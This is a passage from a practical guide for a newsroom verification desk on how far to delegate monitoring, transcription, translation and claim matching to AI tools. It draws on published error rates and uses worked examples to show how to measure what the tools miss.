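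The rule can also favour delegation that would cause more expected harm than the human process, because it lets saved time offset harm. If human and AI errors are equally harmful, delegation is safe, in the sense of adding no expected harm, only when p(1 − d) is no greater than q. With 50% detection, the example fails this condition at every value of L. An editor should be wary of accepting the extra harm to save the desk time when other people would suffer it.

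### Measuring what reviewers catch

The share of errors that reviewers catch, d, is the number a desk is least likely to know. The desk can estimate it by planting errors, such as changing "depot" to "market" in some translations, and counting how many the reviewers find. Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers this way in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted information. People probably find missing sentences hard to notice too, so the desk should delete some material as well as alter it.

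Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when one item in ten was a target. A more accurate tool can therefore leave more errors undetected. If the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 70%, undetected errors rise from 1% of items to 1.5%.

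Detection also depends on how much a reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that could look up lines in company accounts. It caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it truthfully that only 2% of drafts were defective, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. The experiment involved no people, but a tired editor who has seen 50 good translations in a row may well behave similarly.

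### Setting the delegation level

The same rule can be used to compare delegation levels. At level 3, a person who checks one output in ten spends a tenth of the review time and can catch errors only in the outputs they check. At level 4, nobody reviews anything, so r and d are both zero. With the invented numbers, the total for the person working alone is 60 + 0.02L minutes per item.

| Arrangement | Cost of delegation per item, in minutes | Delegation wins when |
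|---|---|---|
| Level 2, review catches 90% of errors | 10 + 0.01L | L has any value |
| Level 2, review catches 50% | 10 + 0.05L | L is below about 1,667 |
| Level 3, one output in ten checked, review catches 90% of errors in those | 1 + 0.091L | L is below about 831 |
| Level 4, no review | 0.1L | L is below 750 |

The desk can accept only slightly more serious errors at level 3 than at level 4, because checking a tenth of the output removes few of them. The sample is more useful for noticing when the error rate rises. If L is too high for all of these arrangements, the desk can keep the tool at level 1, as a source of suggestions, or find a better way to check its output.

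A desk needs plenty of evidence before it reduces checking. If a tool makes no errors in n trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). After 300 trials without an error, the rate could still be about 1%, since a tool with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials. To show that a tool errs no more often than the person in the example, at 2%, the desk needs about 150 trials without an error. It needs that many in each language. After only 50 Arabic translations without an error, the error rate in Arabic could still be about 6%. The trials must also be a random sample of the real work. Fifty clips from one clear-spoken broadcaster would reveal little about how well the tool handles shouting recorded on a phone.

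### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the model, the instructions and the tools that were tested. Providers replace their models often, and a new version may be worse at some tasks, as Bellingcat found when it tested AI on working out where photographs were taken. Extra training can also improve a model at one step and make it worse at another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a version of GPT-4o with extra security training was more precise at extracting technical traces of attacks (88% against 82%), but it found an average of 0.38 useful additional pages per incident, while the ordinary version found 3.54.

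Small differences in score may be due to chance. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that the same model's score can vary by three or four percentage points between runs. The desk should run the old and new versions several times on the same cases, and compare the results for each case as well as the total scores. It should also keep adding newly closed cases, because a later model may have learned the answers to old ones.

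A local model stays the same until the desk replaces it, so retesting is easier to plan. With a cloud model, the desk should use a fixed version if the provider offers one and record which version produced each output. After any change to the model, its instructions or its search tool, a task at level 3 or 4 should go back to level 2 until the new version passes the test.

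## Monitoring sources, transcribing and translating

A desk following 200 channels needs software that reduces the material to a list an editor can get through in a morning. The British charity Full Fact has built such a system and described each step in detail.

### From a broadcast to a ranked list

The system collects newspaper articles, television, radio, podcasts, online video, social media posts and Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament. Users choose which sources to follow. Software transcribes speech and splits all the text into sentences. Full Fact puts the total at about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday.

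Several models then label the sentences. One model assigns topics from a fixed list of 17, such as health and education. Full Fact trained it on 10,000 labelled articles (Full Fact, *How AI can help fact checkers*, 2025). Another model identifies the type of claim. "Unemployment fell by 2%" is a claim about a quantity, which a fact-checker can look up. The system drops predictions such as "Unemployment will fall next year" because nobody can check them yet. This step cuts hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands.

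Each remaining claim gets a score for check-worthiness, or how likely it is to be worth a fact-checker's time. In a version that Full Fact launched in May 2025, keyword lists pick out topics such as asylum or energy, and a generative model ranks the claims. The newsletter News Machines reports that the ranking favours specific, measurable claims that affect many people over personal experiences that nobody could verify.

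The system can also rank claims by likely harm. *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025) describes a score that combines how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely people are to act on it. Scoring how wrong a claim is requires a rough guess at the verdict before anyone has checked it. Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks AI whether a claim is true, and fact-checkers still decide what to investigate. But if the model underestimates how wrong a claim is, the claim may rank too low for anyone to read it.

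Finally, the system groups repeated claims and shows fact-checkers the highest-scoring ones each morning, with links to the original clips. Grouping saves a lot of reading, but it can hide separate events. Captions about airstrikes on two different towns may differ by a single word, and if the software merges them, the editor will see only one strike.

Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* counts 29 organisations in 14 countries that used the tools that year. Its *How we use AI in our editorial work* gives a figure of more than 45 organisations in 30 countries, which appears to include past users. Some of them stopped using the tools because funding ended. Members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network lost access after Google withdrew its funding in 2025.

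Those Arabic-language organisations provide the best evidence of what the system does for its users. Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey of 15 of them, in which 13 said the tools had significantly speeded up their work and 13 said they could follow more outlets. Seven said they could now check speeches live, which they couldn't do before. However, more than 25 organisations had used the tools, and those that didn't answer may have been less pleased. Like Newtral's estimate, the survey measured the time saved but not how many claims the tools missed.

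None of these accounts gives an error rate. David Corney, Full Fact's senior data scientist, told visiting German media executives in 2025 that the team doesn't miss important things. He may be right, but nobody can confirm that by looking only at the claims the system finds.

### How well models pick claims worth checking

Researchers have worked on check-worthiness for over a decade. ClaimBuster, a data set from 2015, divided statements from US presidential debates into non-factual, factual but not worth checking, and worth checking. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that models trained on labelled examples consistently beat prompted LLMs in CheckThat!, a later series of research competitions. *MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026) found the same when comparing trained models with LLMs given no examples, using 123,722 texts in 16 languages. A desk with a good archive of labelled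 cases therefore has a reason to train a small classifier, as Full Fact did.

A desk without labelled cases can start by giving an LLM its written criteria. *When Hate Meets Facts* also describes a 2024 evaluation in which LLMs that followed the annotators' guidelines matched trained models on most data sets. Precision will be lower on a real stream of posts than on *MultiCW*, where half of the texts are worth checking.

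How much a claim matters is also hard to judge from its wording. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) assessed 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI had, or may have, produced. Fact-checkers had chosen all of these claims, yet the paper found that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Neither a model nor an editor ranking claims as they appear can determine how many people will believe them.

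### The claims that never reach the list

An editor who opens a false alarm sees the mistake, but a missed post leaves no trace.

Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, measured both kinds of error. They used an LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, to list the claims in tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. They grouped the tweets by topic and by which accounts retweeted one another, then gave the model 30 tweets at a time from the same group. To test the results, Chausson read 24 of these batches (720 tweets) and listed the claims by hand.

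When the model attributed a claim to a tweet, it was right 88% of the time for the election and 87% for the World Cup. But it found only 56% of the claims on Chausson's list for the election and 63% for the World Cup, counting partial matches. Exact matches came to 29% and 23%. Most of the wrong attributions overstated what the tweet said, for instance by turning a complaint that FIFA had enabled a situation into "FIFA is corrupt". The model also sometimes took sarcasm literally.

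A fact-checking desk shouldn't expect the same percentages, because Chausson and Ross were studying political opinion. They asked the model for the main judgements and accusations and told it to leave out reports of specific events, which are what a desk investigating an airstrike needs. Only one person compiled the reference list, though a second annotator confirmed nearly all the entries in a sample.

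With any such tool, mistakes in the output are easier to find than omissions. An editor could find the mistakes among the 165 claims that the model extracted from the election batches by opening the tweets behind them, but those claims would not help the editor find the 148 that the model missed.

Chausson and Ross warn that a model may overlook claims that contradict a dominant narrative, because its training data contained fewer like them. They did not test this. In a war, the overlooked claims may be those of the people being bombed.

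Recall also depends on how the desk groups material before giving it to the model. When Chausson and Ross mixed tweets at random instead of grouping related ones, recall fell to 48% and 51%. A filtering rule outside the model can discard far more than the model does. After merging equivalent claims, they set aside every group with fewer than five supporting tweets, which removed 8,310 of the 9,332 groups in the election data. That rule suits a study of what large communities believe, but a news desk using it would have discarded the Dorvana video on the morning it appeared, when only one channel had posted it.

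### Estimating what the tool missed

The desk can estimate recall from a random sample of rejected posts. Suppose the tool's flags include F relevant posts and it rejects N posts. An investigator reads n of the rejected posts and finds m relevant ones. Then

recall ≈ F / (F + N × m/n).

The monitoring tool in the earlier example flagged 585 of 10,000 posts and rejected the other 9,415. Of the flagged posts, 90 were relevant. If an investigator reads 1,000 of the rejected posts and finds one that is relevant, the tool probably missed about nine in total. Its recall is then about 90/(90 + 9.4), or 91%.

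One relevant post in the sample gives only a rough estimate of recall, however. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so the tool could have missed anywhere from almost no relevant posts to 52, which puts recall between 63% and nearly 100%. If the desk repeats the check on ten batches of this size and finds ten relevant posts among 10,000 rejected ones, the range narrows to between 84% and 95%. Each sample of 1,000 takes nearly three hours to check at ten seconds a post.

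The desk can use those hours better by reading more of the posts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. It then has to weight the relevant posts it finds. If it reads every post just below the threshold but only one in 20 of the lowest-scoring posts, each relevant post counts once in the first group and as 20 in the second.

For broadcasts, the sample should come from the original recordings, because a sentence the software fails to transcribe won't be among the rejected ones. Losses also compound from step to step. If transcription preserves 95% of the relevant claims, the classifier keeps 90% of those, and 80% of what remains ranks high enough for an editor to read, only 68% of the relevant claims reach the editor. Somebody therefore has to watch a few randomly chosen half-hours from beginning to end.

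Published fact-checks are a poor substitute for this sample. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out that fact-checkers look for claims that are prominent, widely shared, potentially harmful or useful for teaching, and that they drop some investigations that prove inconclusive. A test on published cases would also leave out any claims the desk has always overlooked.

Even a good sample can't include posts from channels the desk doesn't follow. To check for those, the desk can log relevant posts that reach it through readers or other newsrooms and count how many its own system had found.

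### Why speech models write sentences nobody spoke

Automatic transcription commonly gets names wrong. A less familiar error is inserting a complete, grammatical sentence where nobody was speaking. Most of the measurements concern Whisper, a free speech model from OpenAI that covers 99 languages and is still used in many products.

Whisper's encoder converts sound into numbers, and its decoder predicts the text piece by piece from those numbers and the words it has already produced. The decoder is a language model, much like the ones behind chatbots. When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the words. When there is only wind or music, the sound provides little information, and the decoder produces text that was common in its training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) adds that the decoder cannot output silence and can only stop producing text, which is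 what it does worst.

The best-known early study is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024). According to Zolkepli's summary, it tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these invented passages, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied false authority. Transcripts of speakers who paused for longer contained more of them.

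Recordings with no speech produce far higher rates of invented text. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper's large-v3 version on 301,317 such files and got words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the invented text, probably because the model had learned from online videos. An editor would spot those phrases quickly, but about a third of the invented texts appeared only once in the experiment, so a list of known phrases wouldn't catch them.

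Zolkepli's 2026 tests of the same version gave even higher rates. The model produced words on 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other sounds. The audio and settings differed from those Barański and colleagues used, and researchers also count inventions differently. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any output as an invention. By that standard, the rate in Zolkepli's tests was 100% for all three kinds of clip, because the model always wrote at least a punctuation mark.

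For a newsroom, the type of recording is more informative than any of these averages. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for clips where a model either repeated itself at length or wrote words where a speech detector had found no speech. Such clips made up 0.05% of parliamentary recordings, 0.39% of conference calls, 2.94% of meetings recorded with distant microphones and 54.70% of YouTube clips with heavy background noise. A tool that has transcribed parliament accurately for a year may still invent a sentence when transcribing the footage of smoke in Dorvana.

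The rate of ordinary mistakes also varies greatly by language. Large-v3 got 3.5% of words wrong in a standard test of clear English and 31.8% wrong in real Malaysian speech, where one sentence may move between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. In short test clips from 58 languages, its character error rate was below 15% in 35 and at least 15% in the other 23. A version that a Malaysian group had trained further on Malay did just as well as large-v3 in English, so an English test would not have revealed that, in the typical language of the 58, it made more errors than there were characters to transcribe.

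### Removing the invented text

The most effective single remedy that Barański and colleagues tested was a voice activity detector, software that cuts out stretches without speech before transcription. On clear speech with noise added before or after it, the better of two detectors reduced the share of transcripts with detected inventions from about 21% to 0.2%. The word error rate, which can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors, fell from 105% to 8%. The 0.2% figure is probably too low, since the researchers counted only repetition and phrases on their own list. The large fall in word errors is better evidence that the detector works.

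The speech in that test was easy, though. Whisper had transcribed every clip correctly before the researchers added noise. On a phone recording, a detector could mistake a distant shout for noise and cut out words the investigator needs.

Training a model to stay silent when nobody is speaking can also make it miss real speech. A second Malaysian version of Whisper in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the test phrases that were actually in the audio, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also produced nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, which matters because witnesses to an explosion tend to shout the same word several times. Zolkepli's own best version raised phrase recovery to 82.7% but still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

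These figures are for Whisper models, and a commercial service may do better or worse. Two products that use the same Whisper model can also behave differently. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, lacks several of the settings that Whisper's own software uses to reject silence and repetition. A desk should therefore test the whole product, including on some recordings without speech.

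A reviewer has to play the recording to find invented sentences, because they look like all the others in the transcript. This is quick for someone who knows the language if the transcript has time codes. The best places to start are long pauses, music and loud noise.

### How one word changes a finding

Translation adds its own errors to those already in the transcript, which even a perfect translation would carry over.

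Machine translation of clear, standard prose between major languages is now good enough for most reading. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, ranks them by human ratings. A high average rating is a good reason to choose a system, but it does not show an investigator whether the system correctly translated the one or two words in a passage that may decide the finding.

Mistranslating a negation can reverse the meaning of a witness's statement. In written Arabic, *hadha ma qasafuh* normally means "this is what they shelled". But *ma* can also mean "not", and in several spoken dialects nearly the same words would mean "they didn't shell this one". If a witness says this while filming a clinic, the translation determines whether the statement is evidence that the clinic was shelled or that it was spared.

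Ranks and place names cause similar trouble. In Russian, a *polkovnik* is a colonel and a *podpolkovnik* is a lieutenant colonel. If noise on a recording obscures the first syllable of *podpolkovnik*, investigators may look for the wrong officer and attribute an order to the wrong unit. The name of the Syrian town al-Bab means "the door", so when a man says he is at al-Bab, the translation may read "I'm at the door". An investigator who reads that won't search for the town.

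Slang and coded speech are harder because a literal translation can be correct but fail to convey the meaning. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers call the dead "200s" and the wounded "300s". "We have three 200s" means that three people have died, but a monitoring tool that searches English translations for reports of deaths could miss it.

A current LLM will often get all of these right when it has enough context, but a 40-second video provides very little, and the model may give a fluent answer even when the original was unclear. Dialect also needs deliberate work. For the Arabic version of its tools, Full Fact had fact-checkers from the region label examples and review output in both Modern Standard Arabic and regional dialects. Many languages have little text to train on and no organisation doing this work, so a desk that works in one of them should assume that translation is worse until its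 own test shows otherwise.

Two common checks on a translation are less reliable than they seem. One is to translate the English back into the original language and compare. If a model misreads the Arabic sentence as "this is what they shelled", translating that back may well give *hadha ma qasafuh* again, and the misreading will seem correct. The other is to ask a second model. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement may only mean that both were trained on similar text.

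### When a fluent speaker has to listen

A first-pass machine translation is enough for deciding whether to open a post, sorting material by topic, searching an archive, or working out what to ask a witness. An error at this stage may waste time or cause the desk to miss a post. The sample of rejected posts should therefore include some in each language, and someone who speaks that language should read them in the original.

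A fluent speaker must check any words that the desk will quote, paraphrase or rely on as evidence. A paraphrase such as "a witness said the depot was hit" depends on the translation as much as a quotation does. Any passage that the desk uses to establish who acted, where or when must also be checked, even if the words never appear in the article. In the Dorvana case, the whole shout needs checking, since it is only a few seconds long and may reveal what the strike hit.

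The checker has to hear the recording and should know the dialect, because a person who reads formal Arabic well may still misunderstand a shout from a village market. The checker should ideally write down the crucial words before seeing the machine's version, since a plausible translation makes it easy to hear what it says. This takes a few minutes for a short clip. If the desk can't find a suitable speaker before its deadline, it can still publish the footage and leave out what the man shouts.

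### How far to delegate each task

Monitoring can run at level 3 if the desk regularly samples the posts the tool rejects. A desk that reads only the flagged posts is handling the rejected ones at level 4, usually without meaning to.

The level for transcription depends on the recording and its use. Level 4 is reasonable for a searchable archive of clear broadcasts in a language the tool has handled well in tests, and level 3 is reasonable for following speeches live. Noisy phone footage needs level 2 from the start, as does any sentence a reporter will quote.

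The desk can run translation at level 3 for sorting and searching in languages where it has tested the tool and has a speaker who can check a sample. Any passage that supports a finding needs level 2. If the desk has no speaker of the language, it should keep translation at level 1.

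## Finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim

Once the desk knows what a post says, it can search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim. Many fact-checkers publish their results in ClaimReview, a machine-readable format that records the claim, who made it, when it appeared and the verdict. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that the ClaimReview database holds more than 250,000 claims. In a sample of 214,646 of them, fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false and only 4.3% true, so the archive is good for recognising old falsehoods but poor for confirming that something happened.

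Many of these falsehoods also spread across languages. *MultiClaimNet* (2025) groups repeated claims, and nearly half of the roughly 31,000 groups in its largest data set contain more than one language. A fact-checker who searches only in English will miss fact-checks already done in other languages.

Claim matching has two steps. Software first retrieves the stored claims that most resemble the new post, and then a person or a second model decides whether any of them is the same claim. *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025) defines two claims as matching if the same evidence or fact-check can settle both.

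### From a post to a list of candidates

Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. BGE-M3, a widely used multilingual model, produces 1,024 numbers per text. The software then compares the post's vector **a** with each stored claim's vector **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|).

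The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software calculates the vectors for the stored claims in advance, so it can quickly compare a new post with hundreds of thousands of claims.

Developers train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, pulling each pair closer and pushing other texts away. A model can still separate claims that a person would group together. *Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that BGE-M3 split versions of one claim into three groups, partly because some said "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because they were in different languages.

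Many systems add a re-ranker, a second model that reads the post and a candidate fact-check together. It can use details that are lost when each text becomes a separate vector. It is too slow to run on the whole archive, so it only reorders the candidates from a faster first search and can't recover a fact-check which that search missed. One team in the competition described below retrieved 50 candidates with a small embedding model, had an LLM re-rank them, and combined the two rankings into a final ten.

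### How often retrieval finds the right fact-check

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested retrieval in many languages. The competition built on MultiClaim, a data set of 205,751 fact-checked claims and 28,092 social media posts that fact-checkers had linked to those claims. For the final test, the organisers collected new posts and more claims. Each system had to return ten fact-checked claims for every post.

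The score was success@10, the share of posts for which at least one right claim appears among the ten returned. In one part of the competition, systems were given 4,276 posts in ten languages and searched only claims in the same language as the post. In the crosslingual part, they were given 4,000 posts and searched all 272,447 claims. The same team won both parts. The table compares its results with those of two systems that the organisers ran without training them for the task: E5-Large, an embedding model, and BM25, an older method that scores shared words.

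| Test | Stored claims | Winner | E5-Large | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten languages | 583 to 145,287 per language | 96.0% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| English | 145,287 | 91.6% | 81.8% | 75.0% |
| Polish | 8,796 | 92.6% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| Turkish | 12,536 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 79.0% |
| Crosslingual | 272,447 | 85.9% | 63.7% | 60.3% |

Out of 1,000 posts that have a match, the winner would miss about 40 when searching within a language and 141 when searching across languages. In English it would miss 84.

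The 96.0% figure slightly overstates the winner's performance because it weights every language equally. The winner found a match for every Malay post and nearly every Thai one, but those archives held only 686 and 583 claims. Weighting every post equally gives 95.4%, or 46 misses per 1,000 posts.

Peng and colleagues conclude that systems still struggle with unfamiliar languages. The winner averaged 93.7% on Polish and Turkish, which did not appear in the training data, and 96.6% on the other eight languages. Some of that gap may come from the posts themselves, because Polish was also the hardest language for E5-Large and BM25, which were not trained for the task in any language.

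The crosslingual score needs more caution because, by the organisers' count, the post and the claim shared a language in 36% of the pairs. The organisers included these pairs so that systems could not ignore claims in the post's own language. Another 44% linked Hindi posts to English fact-checks. If the winner found about 95% of the same-language matches, it found only about 80% of the cross-language ones. The test included only four pairs linking Arabic posts to French fact-checks, so a desk matching those languages would learn little from the overall figure.

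Translating everything into English first worked about as well as using a multilingual model on the originals. A desk can therefore choose whichever is more convenient, if machine translation is good enough for its languages.

### Why a desk may miss more

Every post in the competition had a matching fact-check, so the scores do not measure how the systems perform when there is no match. In that case, the systems still return ten claims, and someone has to recognise that none of them matches the post.

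The posts may also have been unusually easy to match. The organisers found them by following links in fact-checking articles, so the stored claim often summarises the same post used as the query. In practice, the earlier fact-check will usually be about someone else's version of the claim.

A check of 100 pairs from the original MultiClaim data found that about 15% of the links depend on an image or video, so text alone can't establish those matches. The winner could still score 96% because it only had to include the right claim among ten results, and a caption that mentions a flood rules out most of the archive. The Dorvana video would need a search for earlier copies of the footage as well as a text search.

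Missing labels, by contrast, lower the scores. When researchers inspected the claims retrieved for 87 posts, they found many true matches that the data set did not record, especially across languages. If a system returns one of these but no recorded match, the scoring counts a miss. The test posts also end in March 2024, so the competition did not test how well systems match claims about later events.

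Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *When Claims Evolve*, tested how well embedding models rank fact-checks for less familiar claims. They used mean average precision, which is 1 when all the right fact-checks are at the top of the list and falls as they appear lower. The strongest model, NV-Embed-v2, scored about 0.97 on a standard set of tweets but 0.64 on 721 new claims, most of them from five fact-checking organisations. The new claims were much longer and came from another platform and period, which is roughly the change a tool faces when a fact-checking desk starts using it.

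Small edits to a claim can also make earlier fact-checks harder to find. Putting a claim in capital letters lowered one older model's score by 35 points out of 100, and NV-Embed-v2's by less than one. But when the researchers replaced all the names in a claim and searched full fact-checking articles, NV-Embed-v2's score fell by 13 points, and the drop was still nearly 12 points after re-ranking.

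One remedy is to have an LLM rewrite the post as a plain statement before searching. On the new claims, this raised a small embedding model's score from 0.53 to 0.58 but barely improved NV-Embed-v2's. An investigator can do the same by hand, searching once with the original wording and again with a short sentence that leaves out insults and hashtags.

Progress since then is harder to measure because the 2026 CheckThat! competition had no task on matching claims to earlier fact-checks. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes tasks on finding scientific sources, checking numerical claims and writing fact-checks. Finding sources is similar to matching claims, and *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that re-ranking with an LLM supplied about three-quarters of its system's improvement over BM25. The fourth-placed system in SemEval, by contrast, used no re-ranker.

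Claim2Vec is the newest embedding model for fact-checked claims. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga made it by training BGE-M3 on 28,000 pairs of similar claims, then tested it on grouping about 42,400 claims. The training made the model noticeably better at recognising the same claim in different words, reducing wrong splits from 8,474 to 6,383. It became only slightly better at keeping different claims apart, with wrong merges falling from 3,495 to 3,258. Error rates remained higher in some languages, including Czech, Greek, Hebrew and Persian. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga have not yet tested the model on retrieval.

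### Letting an LLM sort the candidates

Most retrieved results are irrelevant, so investigators may want an LLM to remove them. Three 2025 studies led by Ivan Vykopal measured parts of this task.

In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) had people label 16,000 pairs of posts and retrieved claims in 20 languages. Only 16% of the pairs were relevant, so a model that rejected every pair would be right 84% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 46 out of 100. The best of seven LLMs scored 83 when the post and claim were in the same language and 81 when they were in different languages. About 65% of the 420 mistakes the researchers reviewed came from treating a shared topic as a shared claim. This mistake was common with claims about vaccines and with different statements by the same person.

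Human annotators found the task hard too. Their agreement was 0.60 before the main labelling and 0.62 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A desk that wants consistent matches from a model should first get its staff to agree on what counts as a match.

A second study, *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025), retrieved 50 candidates for each of 1,000 posts and asked LLMs to keep the relevant ones. Mistral Large had the best balance, removing 90% of the irrelevant candidates and losing 15% of the relevant ones, while the worst model lost 44% of the relevant ones.

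Suppose one in 50 candidate fact-checks matches the claim. A filter as good as Mistral Large would cut the other 49 to about five, which saves a lot of reading. But if a desk used it to filter results from the competition's winning system, the combined system would miss nearly 190 matches per 1,000 instead of 40. Moving doubtful candidates down the list would save most of that time without hiding them.

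The third study shows how much the choice of model matters. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) found that an E5 embedding model put the right claim first for 38.8% of posts, in the top ten for 82.9% and in the top 20 for 88.5%. Having the small LLM Qwen3 8B check relevance raised the share of posts with the right claim first to 63.1%, while using Llama 3.1 8B instead brought practically no gain.

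That study also found that embedding models return some items far too often. The item that the E5 model most often ranked first was a fragment of JavaScript that software had saved as a claim. It ranked first for 12 posts, with an average similarity of 0.81. The model's top results nearly all scored between 0.8 and 1, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean an 81% chance of a match.

Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga reported the highest accuracy. They had one LLM write the instructions and another apply them, and the best combination classified 96.9% of 1,000 pairs correctly. Half of those pairs were true matches, but a list of 50 candidates might contain only one. A model that wrongly accepts 2% of the other 49 would then produce about one false match per post.

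All these LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The desk's own test should include posts that had no earlier fact-check.

### A near match that must be rejected

A search should find earlier fact-checks even when the claim is worded differently, but a single changed word can determine whether an old fact-check applies. Suppose a post in November 2026 says "40 new clinics opened in the north this year". This claim and the archive below are invented.

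| Stored claim and finding | Difference | Does it settle the new claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "40 new clinics opened in the north this year", November 2024. False: 12 opened. | Year | No. The 2024 count says nothing about 2026. |
| "40 new clinics opened in the south this year", November 2026. True. | Place | No. Someone still has to count clinics in the north. |
| "The health minister said 40 new clinics opened in the north this year", November 2026. False: the minister never said it. | The claim is about a speaker | No. The fact-checkers investigated the quotation and did not count clinics. |
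| "The north did not get 40 new clinics in 2026", November 2026. True: 12 opened. | Opposite meaning | Yes, and the new claim is false. |

The first stored claim is the most dangerous because its wording is identical to the post's. The embedding model will give the two a similarity of 1 unless it also receives the dates. The last stored claim is a real match, but software that copied its verdict would label the false post "true".

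If two politicians make the same claim about the number of clinics, one count settles both, but a fact-check of whether one politician said something can't show whether the other did. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes useful instructions for a model to check the speaker, the statement and the time separately, and not to treat a figure for another year as a refutation. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers and is unrelated to the Greek fact-checkers, also requires matching claims to have the same scope. In an audit of 600 pairs, its matching had a precision of 96.4% and a recall of 94.1%, though it only compared claims within a single paper.

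Requiring every detail to agree would rule out some valid matches. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga describe a pair of claims about the series *Friends*. One was that it would stay on Netflix in 2019, and the other was that Netflix had announced it would disappear after 2018. Their models rejected the pair as contradictory, but the two claims match because the same evidence settles both.

An ordinary database filter handles dates better than an embedding model does. When Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues used an embedding model to search for fact-checks from a given period, only 2% of its results were on the correctly filtered list. ClaimReview already stores dates, so a tool can filter by them and show them beside each candidate.

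### When software applies the old verdict

An investigator who sees the post and the 2024 claim side by side, with their dates, can reject the match in seconds. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that works this way and gives each match a score and a link to the original fact-check. The investigator spends a little time reading a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't reach the public.

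If software attaches an old verdict automatically, nobody checks whether it applies to the new video. Suppose a 2023 fact-check of "Airstrike on the market in Dorvana" found that the video showed a fire in another country, and a new, genuine video has the same caption. The software would label evidence of a real attack as false, possibly on every copy, and the witness who filmed it would have to persuade a platform to correct the mistake. An AI agent that finds the old verdict while gathering evidence could make the same error.

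Meta's software automatically finds and labels near-exact copies of images and videos that fact-checkers have already rated. When content only seems to make the same claim, the software passes it to fact-checkers.

This caution can also let deceptive posts spread. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, said that the company's narrow approach may have left a deceptive post without a rating, and that extending ratings to a broader category of very similar videos could have significantly limited the harm. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes another case, in which about 100,000 people viewed a manipulated protest video. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had already labelled similar videos false, but nobody reviewed this one, which was in their queue. The Oversight Board concluded that it should have counted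 as near-identical, but accepted that this is difficult to judge at scale.

These cases are a good reason to recognise more edited copies of the same footage, but not to label posts automatically just because their captions are similar. A cropped copy of a false video still shows the same false scene, but the same caption can accompany different footage.

### How far to delegate each step

Retrieval can run at level 3. When the tool misses an earlier fact-check, the desk usually investigates from scratch, which may waste a day but seldom harms anyone. As with monitoring, the desk has to sample for misses. It should take some posts for which the tool found nothing useful and search by hand, in several languages, for fact-checks of them. If an LLM deletes candidates before anyone sees them, the desk should also check some of the deleted candidates.

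Deciding whether two claims are the same needs level 2. A person should read the post, the stored claim and the fact-check itself before the desk reuses a verdict, and should compare the footage if the claim depends on it. Software can label near-exact copies of an image or video at level 3, but only if the old verdict is about the footage itself and not a caption that may have changed.

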